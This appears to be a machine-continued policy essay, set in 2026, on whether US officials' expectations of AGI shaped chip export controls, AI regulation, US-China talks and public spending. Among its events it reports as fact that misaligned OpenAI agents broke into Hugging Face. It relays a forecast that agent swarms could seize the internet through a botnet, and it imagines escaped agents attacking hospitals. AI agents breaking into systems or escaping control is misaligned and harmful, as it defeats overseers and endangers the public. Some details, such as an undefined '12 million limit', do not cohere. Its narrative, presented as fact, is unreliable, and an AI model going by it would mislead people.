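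Trump's administration at first went further than Biden's by restricting the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In August 2025 it allowed H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to license the much stronger H200, but not Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing* on chip controls said the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available to China, and that China did not plan to make an equally good chip for two years.

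The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into law in January. Officials now judge applications case by case instead of starting from a presumption of denial. Under the rule published in the Federal Register, a seller may ship China no more than half as many of a given chip as it ships to US customers. If a seller shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could ship 500,000 to China, a third of the two countries' total. Sellers also have to show that the exports won't delay American orders.

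A government that expected AGI within a few years, and thought that whoever had it first would dominate, would be unlikely to agree to this. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) defended the sales on similar grounds, arguing that the critics' case depended on superintelligence being close and that AI progress had reached a plateau. Progress in 2026 has made the plateau claim look badly wrong. The first claim still helps explain the decision, because an administration whose AI adviser had publicly called imminent AGI a distraction had less reason to refuse.

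The sales don't prove that everyone in the government disbelieved in near-term AGI, because trade bargaining could have led even a believer to sell. In May 2025 the US restricted exports of chip design software after China suspended exports of rare earth metals and magnets, which many factories need. The US lifted the restriction in July, once China agreed to resume some exports. That September the US extended its trade blacklist to affiliates of the listed companies, but it later suspended the change from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

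A president might expect AGI in three years and still give way to a Chinese threat that could close car plants next month. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, the former adviser said that Biden's team also considered Chinese retaliation before acting in 2022 and kept the controls narrow partly to avoid it. Bargaining is unlikely to fully explain the H20 licences, though, since their visible price was a payment by Nvidia to the US government.

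Nvidia's lobbying also mattered. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, had to appeal to Trump personally to persuade him to drop the H20 ban. At a press conference in August, Trump called the chip "obsolete", and two analysts told The Wire China that this sounded like Nvidia's private talking points. But Nvidia had lobbied Biden's officials hard with little success, so lobbying alone cannot explain the sales, and Trump's government must also have been more willing to listen.

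By then, many people who might have objected had left. The administration had closed the National Security Council's technology directorate, which had helped design the original controls, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had lost at least 30 percent of its export policy and licensing staff. "Imagine trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists," a former official said. If a president decides after talking mainly to the seller, the decision is weak evidence of how the wider government weighed any forecast.

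The administration explained its policy by saying that dependence on American chips is useful. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reports Amodei's argument that selling chips to China would defeat the aim of winning market share, because the chips can help improve Chinese models. Sriram Krishnan countered that the exports slow Huawei's progress by taking revenue from it. Axios objected that, by the same reasoning, the administration slows Nvidia down by taking a cut of its sales.

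Officials who held this view could sincerely support the sales, but the sales would have been a poor bet for anyone who expected a decisive contest before the dependence had time to become useful. Doubt about near-term AGI best explains why the administration felt free to make the trade. Lobbying and bargaining better explain why it sold these particular chips when it did.

### What the controls did to China

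The controls limited how many American chips China bought. Nvidia's sales there almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, but China's share of its revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent. If that share had stayed at 21 percent and Nvidia's other sales had been the same, the company would have sold nearly 80 percent more to China in 2024. This is a rough estimate of the sales the rules prevented, because the figures include chips for video games as well as AI and leave out chips that reached China through other countries.

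Chinese laboratories have built strong models despite having fewer chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls constrain Chinese computing power, but credits DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data. DeepSeek also had good hardware. The company says it trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia designed to fit under the 2022 threshold. Its success is therefore partly evidence that the limit was badly drawn, and can't show what the company would have achieved under a tighter limit or with as many H100s as it wanted.

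China's own production remained small. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that China would make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, less than a fifth of the number of AI chips it is estimated to have added in 2024. Two months later, Sacks criticised Biden's rules for assuming that China couldn't make enough chips to export. The low estimates of Huawei's output in Anthropic's 2026 paper support Lutnick's view.

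The controls on chipmaking equipment were weaker than those on chips. Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make many of the best machines, agreed to less than Washington wanted. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, pointed out to Buchanan that exports of this equipment to China doubled after the controls began. Chinese companies may have been stocking up before the rules tightened. Buchanan said that a more aggressive government could have used the same worldwide power over equipment as over chips.

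Smuggling is harder to measure. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, wrote a critical report on it in March 2025, and within an hour Nvidia asked him for a meeting. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang insisted at the time that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. On December 3, 2026, he told a Senate hearing that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). His testimony is evidence that smuggling happens, but it doesn't establish how much.

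Permission to sell chips also doesn't guarantee that China will buy them. In September 2025, a month after the H20 deal, Beijing told its large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, concluded that H200 sales would ease China's shortage in the short term without changing its drive to make its own chips. If they are right, the sales help Chinese laboratories now without creating the dependence on US chips that was supposed to justify them. Beijing's reluctance is also odd for a government racing to build AGI, which would want every good chip it could get.

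### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries under the existing controls on shipments. On November 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* announced limits on this practice, saying that it let companies get around those controls. "Super intelligence" in the title means AI.

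Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence to supply chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide more than the 12 million limit to companies based in China or certain other countries. A Malaysian operator with 5,000 H200s could rent 500 of them to a Chinese company without exceeding the limit, but not 1,000. Splitting the 1,000 between two sites would still exceed it if the sites work as one system. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

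Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government considers likely routes for diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule took effect on November 19 and formally repealed most of Biden's worldwide licensing system.

The timing suggests that a scandal was the cause. According to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), Huang had resigned from Nvidia the week before, after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. Nvidia reinstated him on November 23 (NPR, *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*, 2026). A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company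 (Newsweek, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

The rule's authorship was unusual too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The administration had also left the bureau's staff out when it drafted the 2025 restrictions on chip design software, long before the scandal, so their exclusion this time doesn't necessarily mean that the White House was in a hurry.

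Much of the rule was probably in preparation already, since a week would be very little time to write all of it. Chinese companies had been training models in Southeast Asian data centres for years. By June 2026 the bureau had confirmed that Chinese-owned companies needed licences for advanced chips anywhere outside the United States, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Morrison Foerster say lawyers had generally expected some of the changes. The rule also tightens checks on the factories that make and package chips for foreign designers, a change with no obvious connection to Megaspeed.

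The scandal may have determined when the rule came out and how strict it was. Officials expected hard questions from Congress about diversion, and the industry's most effective lobbyist had just lost his job. The suspension of the blacklist rule was also due to end on November 9, which could explain the date equally well. Nobody outside the government can tell how much each cause mattered without drafts or internal messages.

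The rule can be explained without a forecast of AGI, and its contents are evidence that such a forecast didn't drive it. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes doesn't include an end to direct H200 sales. A Chinese company could still apply to buy the chips and keep them, even though Washington could more easily cut off rented access later. Officials who thought the next few years would be decisive would have had more reason to stop the sales first.

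## Regulation, calls to slow down and talks with Beijing

Regulation conflicts more directly than chip controls with the aim of beating China, because it could slow American AI laboratories, while chip controls cost American companies sales. The expectation that AGI will arrive soon could be a reason to regulate, but American officials have seldom made that argument, and they have cited China far more often than any date for AGI.

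### The China argument before 2026

California came close to regulating the most powerful models in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required anyone who spent more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The state could have sued if the model helped cause a disaster. Opponents warned that the bill would give China the lead, but the legislature passed it.

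Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost, when a smaller model in a risky setting might be more dangerous. The China argument was prominent in the campaign against the bill, but no public evidence shows that it decided the outcome. A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents.

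President Biden's 2023 order required companies training the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) recounts that Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and told his agencies to plan how to sustain America's global dominance in AI. The resulting AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, gave no date for AGI. It advised agencies to steer AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules, but it also called for the government to fund research on controlling AI systems and to test leading models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Officials could want those tests without expecting AGI, since existing models were already getting better at helping with both.

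Republicans in Congress also tried to override state laws. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, and supporters argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China. Amodei opposed the ban in The New York Times, writing that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, which made ten years far too long. This is a rare case of someone using a short timeline to argue about a particular bill. The Senate removed the ban 99 to 1, but Amodei's forecast probably made little difference, because many senators were worried about children's safety and states' rights. In December Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He justified it by describing a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI.

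### Testing frontier models

The administration became more interested in safety after the briefing on Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026. On May 4 The New York Times reported that the White House was considering a working group to oversee tests of powerful models before their release. The Future of Life Institute welcomed the news, calling Mythos a wake-up call and saying that the plan amounted to admitting that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*).

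The order Trump signed in June was weaker than the reported plan and let companies decide whether the government would review their new models. But in the same month, according to Garekar, the administration banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export control law because Congress had passed no law on AI safety.

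The ban suggests that competition with China doesn't rule out restraining an American laboratory. The government took two of the country's best models off the market while it believed China was less than a year behind. It acted because of something existing models might do, and didn't need a forecast.

### The September call to slow down

Pressure to slow down had been growing inside the laboratories. According to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026), 1,134 people who work at the laboratories called on Washington in a July letter to develop ways of controlling how fast AI advances. In early September OpenAI's chief scientist said that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed.

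On September 12 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, joined them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was his alarm at the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. He warned that within six to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

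This forecast has a very short timeline, though it concerns one danger and doesn't depend on AGI. Amodei had seen little point in the pause some people proposed in 2023, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared research on those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thought researchers had plenty to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

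His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

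Training would continue, but companies would spend longer making each model safe. Sam Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, also agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled support.

Trump answered the next day that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He said guardrails were possible but blamed "negative forces" for raising things he said wouldn't happen. On September 14 he phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference, called the warnings a hoax and said, "The robots are not going to be taking over the world."

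David Sacks attacked the motives behind the proposal, accusing Amodei of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that protect established companies from newer rivals. He also pointed out that AI companies could face huge lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He wrote that if the companies were frightened of their own unreleased models, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission."

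Sacks was right about the first step, which Anthropic took alone. The second step is different because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. Stanciuc reports that Amodei had asked Washington for a waiver for that reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticized Amodei from the other side. He agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but he noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubted that the industry should police itself. Sacks was also suspicious of Amodei's interests, but he concluded that the government should stay out.

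Congress was divided too. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" but said losing the edge over China would threaten national security. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, wanted decisive action to slow development. AsiaOne notes that neither proposed concrete steps, and elections were seven weeks away.

On September 29 Trump gathered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia at the White House, where they signed a one-page accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as deliberately light. The accord called for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. This is close to Amodei's first step, so the warnings may have had some effect. But Basu summed up the terms as "police yourselves", while pressing ahead and projecting optimism. Amodei called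 the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

### What a slowdown would cost

Trump's objection has some force. If American laboratories worked at half their usual pace for a year and Chinese ones didn't slow down, the American lead would shrink by six months. Most estimates put that lead at four to seven months, so little or nothing would be left.

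Amodei thought coordinated pacing could preserve the American lead. But he also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk", as ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports. In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejected a halt because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wanted Washington to seek coordination with Beijing while "holding the line on export controls". For the lead to survive, the controls would have to slow Chinese laboratories about as much as pacing slowed American ones. Some of that slowdown might happen even without the controls, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have less to learn from if those models improved more slowly.

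The sequel also proposed principles for a law, including "speed limits" to keep AI from taking over AI research entirely. These limits would restrict how laboratories use their best models internally. An evaluator inside the company, unlike a customer, could check whether it complied.

### Near dangers and near rivals

Trump responded to a warning about a danger six to 12 months away by talking about China. His response doesn't show that warnings about rivals move governments more easily than warnings about danger, because the two usually come with different requests. Companies that warned about China in 2025 often wanted fewer rules and more power plants, which Trump already favoured. The September warning came with a request to help restrain an industry that he credits with lifting the economy.

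Warnings about China have also failed when people used them to argue for burdensome policies. Anthropic asked in 2025 for limits on H20 sales to China, and the administration dropped the limits within months. In 2026 Amodei asked for a slowdown, this time because of a danger rather than a rival, and he did not get one either.

Warnings of danger worked better when officials could see what an existing model could do. After Mythos, they set up voluntary reviews, and in June they briefly banned two models. How much officials would have to give up to meet a request, and whether they can already see the danger, explain these cases at least as well as a preference for warnings about rivals does.

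Other things could have affected Trump's answer in September. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", so Trump may have objected to who was asking, although Altman and Musk made the same request. Trump was also about to host Xi and may not have wanted to look ready to slow down before a negotiation. We can't separate these causes from one episode, but it does show that the support of most leading laboratories was not enough to win government backing for a slowdown. That matters because people often blame the industry's opposition for the lack of rules. The industry was still not united, since Huang sided with the president.

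### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to launch a new round of talks on AI safety. Trump said they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", including on biological, nuclear and cyber risks, according to *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), an article from a pro-Trump policy institute. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* saw uncertain promise in the new channels for dialogue. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials thought the talks could help Washington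 learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities, which would be useful whether or not AGI was near.

Planning continued over the summer. Reuters first reported the planned dialogue on July 21, according to Asia Times. Chinese commentators claimed that Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing the race after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. This claim flatters Beijing and can't explain the May agreement, which came two months before those partnerships.

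Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American preparations and, according to Berkowitz, focused on creating a channel for emergencies. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed AI during trade consultations the weekend before Xi's visit. At the summit, Xi repeated his call to keep AI "always under human control".

The governments then announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements side by side. The wording is almost identical, except that the two governments use different names for AI, even though the White House said both had agreed to use Trump's name for it.

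Sarah Kreps told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in global competition makes it very hard "to take aggressive action together." The modest agreement between the two countries fits that view.

In a speech on November 10, Bessent described goals for the dialogue that did not require either country to slow down. He expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in command of them, and he hoped to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

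Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A fourth meeting is due in Miami in mid-December.

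### What is binding and what is undefined

None of the 2026 agreements in the table is a treaty or a law.

| Agreement | What the parties accepted | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September | Six companies made voluntary promises, which Trump called "morally binding" | Whether laws will follow |
| AI dialogue, September | The governments will exchange views | Whether the talks must produce anything |
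| Incident channel, September | The governments will set up a line for AI incidents | Which incidents count, and what each side must tell the other |
| Military crisis communications, September | The governments will sign a memorandum | Most details |
| Human involvement, November | The leaders agreed on a principle, by Bessent's account | What counts as involvement, and which decisions it covers |

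The gaps in the incident channel could matter most in an emergency. If an American company's agents escaped and began attacking Chinese hospitals, Beijing would want to know quickly that Washington hadn't ordered the attack. But the company might not tell Washington for days, and Washington might hesitate to admit what the agents could do. Berkowitz reports that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, found that the one-page Chinese statement gave few details, including on the military memorandum.

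The Shenzhen principle is vaguer still. Bessent spoke first of human involvement in "any military decisions" and then of a ban on autonomy in "major military actions". A warship's automatic defences might break the first version by shooting down a missile faster than a sailor could react, but they probably wouldn't break the second. It is also unclear how much a person must do. An officer who approves 200 AI-selected targets in an hour takes part in each decision but has 18 seconds to think about it. The principle is broader than the one Biden and Xi accepted for nuclear weapons, but a broad promise about ordinary weapons is harder to check.

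### Did forecasts bring about the talks?

Trump and Xi agreed to the talks in May, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and four months before Amodei's essay, so neither could have started the talks. Mythos came a month before the Beijing meeting, so it could have helped put AI safety on the agenda. The incident channel came later, and either the break-in or the essay could have influenced it. Bessent was working on the channel only a week after Amodei called for global coordination.

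No public memo or later interview shows that a forecast of AGI persuaded Trump or Bessent to negotiate. Bessent spoke of shared risks and serious incidents in his November speech, but the report of the speech mentions no date for AGI. He may still have known the forecasts well, since they had already reached Vance and the leading laboratories were making them publicly.

The agreements are weak evidence of what the officials believed. A hotline for runaway hacking agents would be useful even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, and armies already use AI to help choose targets. A request for inspectors in the largest data centres, or a joint limit on automated research, would have been much better evidence that someone feared superintelligence was imminent.

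Similar talks would probably have happened anyway. Biden's officials had opened a dialogue with China two years before Mythos, although forecasts may have influenced them indirectly, since some of them took AGI seriously. Trump and Xi also planned four meetings in a single year and needed things to announce. AI talks were easy to add to trade consultations already under way and required little of either side. Trade diplomacy best explains why the two governments were negotiating, and AI's demonstrated hacking ability probably explains why AI safety became more urgent. Hacking can't be the whole explanation, because in May Trump also mentioned biological and nuclear risks.

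### Why the word "super intelligence" proves little

On the day the companies signed the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as the preferred term for AI in official documents, as Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Trump also asked Congress to write the term into law. His science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

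Despite its title, the order only renamed existing technology, and it does not show that the president expected machines to surpass people soon. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described it as an effort to rebrand AI amid calls to rein it in. Two weeks earlier, Trump had ridiculed the idea of robots taking over the world. An official who expected superintelligence in the researchers' sense would also have a practical reason to avoid the new usage, because it leaves the government without a separate word for what it would need to prepare for.

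Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Trump said in December he simply likes the word: "It's not artificial, it's super." He added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be a little careful, which suggests some concern but not a timeline.

The change makes official documents harder to use as evidence. When Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence was coming soon, he meant AI that might escape human control. But the White House also uses the term for a competition in which children explore AI. Some federal agencies still write "AI", so a rise in documents that mention "super intelligence" may show only which offices have followed the order.

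## Public spending and private investment

In November 2024, a congressional commission asked for a crash programme to build AGI. This would have cost the government billions, whereas renaming AI cost it almost nothing. Congress didn't create the programme, and the commission's later public proposals were about other technologies. Private companies planned to spend more in 2026 than any such programme probably would have.

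### The request for a Manhattan Project

In its *2024 Report to Congress*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of the report's 32 recommendations. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

They proposed giving the government authority to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, so that a company could build for the AGI programme without worrying about next year's budget. They also proposed that the defence secretary give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders. A manufacturer with orders for cooling equipment from both a hospital and the programme would then have to fill the programme's order first.

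The recommendation included no budget or deadline, and Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission gave no specific investment strategies. The commission also gave a confused definition of AGI, describing it as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains but adding that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Systems could meet the first threshold years before the second, so officials running the programme might not have agreed on whether it had succeeded.

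Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that he had in mind contracts with AI companies, a less dramatic plan than the name suggests. He left the details to the executive branch. Unlike the government project Aschenbrenner wanted, Kuiken's programme might have changed little at the laboratories beyond making the government a very large new customer.

The commissioners offered little evidence that China was racing to AGI. One of them, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that it was, but their almost 800-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always as part of the recommendation. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes their broader assessment that the two countries were "neck and neck" in emerging technologies, with the lead varying by technology.

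Kuiken told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was ahead. He was arguing for a precaution, and his case didn't rely on evidence about China's plans. It became somewhat stronger two months later, when DeepSeek's R1 model surprised much of Washington. But the same argument would justify a crash programme in almost any technology in which a rival could make secret progress. Congress also can't use it to decide how much to spend, because that depends on how likely the surprise is.

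Axios also asked about the danger of losing control of AGI. Kuiken accepted that there were risks, but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. His answer addresses which government should have AGI if one of them can control it, but not the possibility that neither can.

### What Congress did with it

The recommendation got attention. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball described the commission as well respected in Washington and joked that the proposal had lit up every AI policy researcher's phone at once. Ball later helped to write the AI Action Plan, so at least one contributor to the plan knew about the proposal, but the plan contained no such programme.

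In February 2025 the commissioners were still circulating their report among lawmakers and administration officials. Axios reported that Congress was mostly busy with reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending bills by a simple majority. The best-known AI measure in the resulting bill was the ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed. The ban would have required much less federal spending than an AGI programme.

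DeepSeek's success did not revive the proposal either. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, told Axios that its timing was helpful because the administration was considering tighter export controls. A month later Schmidt, Wang and Hendrycks, who were among Washington's most prominent advocates of competing with China, publicly argued against a government AGI project.

### Quantum computers, robots and data

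The AGI programme is missing from the published priorities in USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) and from the public recommendations in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025). The commissioners may not have abandoned it, because one of their ten priorities is classified. The public list describes that priority only as concerning "U.S.-China advanced technology competition", so it could be an AGI programme or something quite different.

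Eight of the 12 commissioners from 2024, including Kuiken, were still serving, so turnover doesn't fully explain the omission. Helberg had left, and Transformer lists him as an under secretary of state in the Trump administration.

The 2025 commissioners did ask for a race to build quantum computers, which could solve some problems that are impractical for ordinary ones. They wanted Congress to adopt a goal called "Quantum First" by 2030, with significant funding. The goal covered codebreaking and other cryptography, drug discovery and new materials. The commissioners presumed that China was "actively racing" to build a quantum computer able to break codes and was probably hiding its best work. They warned that moving first could have irreversible strategic consequences.

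This closely resembles Kuiken's reasoning about AGI a year earlier, but it concerns another technology and adds a deadline. The resemblance suggests that the commission could have asked for a race to AGI without believing any particular forecast. A general fear of being surprised by China was enough to produce the quantum proposal, and may have been enough to produce the AGI one.

The public proposals on AI in 2025 were mostly about chips and machines. The commissioners wanted advanced chips to include tracking technology, and Chinese customers to rent the most powerful exportable chips through the cloud instead of buying them. They proposed a government-owned factory for drones and other unmanned systems, with priority for designs the armed forces could start using within 12 to 24 months. They also asked for a task force on robots and other autonomous systems, complaining that China was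 deploying these at scale while the United States was "mired in pilot programs". Horowitz and Kahn had made much the same complaint about AI in government.

By November 2026 Schriver chaired the commission and Kuiken was vice chair, so the AGI programme's original advocate had gained influence. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has one chapter on how China turns data into an economic and military asset and another on its attempt to control AI technology "from wafer to weights". Radio Free Asia's (2026) summary of the 30 recommendations mentions no AGI programme. The commissioners wanted independent security reviews of Chinese open-weight models before Americans use them in sensitive areas such as critical infrastructure. They also wanted companies that export advanced AI chips to China to prove that the sales would not take manufacturing capacity the United States needed.

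Kuiken had described his new priority in August, when he called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation, according to Guancha (2026), a nationalist Chinese outlet retelling a Reuters report. The commission argued that American companies had largely used up the open internet as training material, while China was collecting data from factories and other physical settings that cannot be copied from websites. Such data would help train robots and driverless cars.

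The commission's staff had also begun to examine adoption. In March, Luong (2026) argued in *Two Loops* that China's cheap, open models create a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements that attract more users. Developers had already built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

The commission's public interest in an AGI programme faded while AI was progressing faster than most forecasters had expected. If the commissioners had made the 2024 proposal mainly because they expected AGI soon, they should have pushed harder for it in 2026. They may have continued to do so in the classified annex, or decided that private companies were already doing the work. But their public work gives little sign that their recommendations depended on when they expected AGI to arrive.

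### The Pentagon's smaller sums

Military budgets are a second test. The Pentagon's AI request grew by roughly 31 percent a year between 2021 and 2024, when it reached $1.8 billion. That was still a very small part of a total defence request of more than $800 billion.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had wanted a larger increase. Transformer reports that the commission's 2021 proposals included a fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending, which would have brought it to about $4 billion from the 2021 level. The commission gave no date for AGI, so its recommendation shows that officials could support a steep rise for ordinary military reasons. Armies already had uses for AI in examining satellite pictures, maintaining aircraft and steering drones.

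The timing also makes concern about AGI an unlikely explanation. The government published its 2024 request in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT appeared, and Pentagon planners would have done much of the work during 2022. Some officials were worried about AGI before then, as the history of the chip controls shows, but the alarm in Washington after ChatGPT came too late to account for most of the increase.

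Advocates of military AI later added AGI to their case. In its *Memorandum for President Trump on the Defense Transition*, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, called AGI probably the most consequential technology of the century. In the same passage, SCSP complained that the Pentagon spends too little on inventions from outside government and often signs contracts for technology that is already outdated. Those problems would matter just as much if the Pentagon were buying better drones rather than AGI.

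To budget for AGI, the Pentagon would probably need to reserve enormous amounts of computing power, protect laboratories from spies, and perhaps pay for training runs. A request of $1.8 billion spread across the armed forces could not have covered much of that.

### When companies outspend the government

The public sums look smaller still beside private ones. The periods below differ, so the figures show only the scale of each effort.

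| Spending or investment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pentagon AI request, 2021 | About $800 million |
| Pentagon AI request, 2024 | $1.8 billion |
| Manhattan Project, total cost in today's money | Roughly $30 billion |
| Stargate, planned over four years from 2025 | $500 billion |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, announced AI spending for 2026 | $650 billion |

At the pace they have announced for 2026, the four technology companies would take about a day to spend as much as the Pentagon's AI request for 2024, and 17 days to spend as much as the Manhattan Project cost. The leading laboratories of the 2020s were trying to build AGI whether or not Congress funded them, whereas no company in the 1940s would have built an atomic bomb on its own.

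Companies were already spending $650 billion, so the missing programme is weaker evidence about what Congress believed. A senator who expected AGI in three years might have seen no reason to add $30 billion. Government could still have contributed things that companies find hard to buy, such as protection from foreign spies or first claim on scarce equipment through a DX rating, which might have mattered more than the money.

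OpenAI once tried to get funding from the US government, but one intelligence official concluded that Altman's 2017 warning about a Chinese AGI project was a sales pitch.

That was only one official's judgement, but ChinaTalk still found no central project eight years later. A secret project could have escaped notice, but it would have had to leave Chinese companies well behind American ones for years. OpenAI got its billions from private investors instead. The episode shows that a warning about Chinese AGI can reach the right officials and still fail to persuade them, especially when the person giving it is asking for money.

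### Investors who need a date and investors who don't

In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. President Trump presented it at the White House, but the money was to come from private investors. In its announcement, OpenAI spoke of building AGI and securing American leadership but did not say when AGI would arrive.

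A large investment in AI doesn't necessarily mean the investor expects AGI soon. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips that will be useful for five years. If renting them out brings in $3 billion a year after running costs, the company gets its money back in a little over three years, even without AGI.

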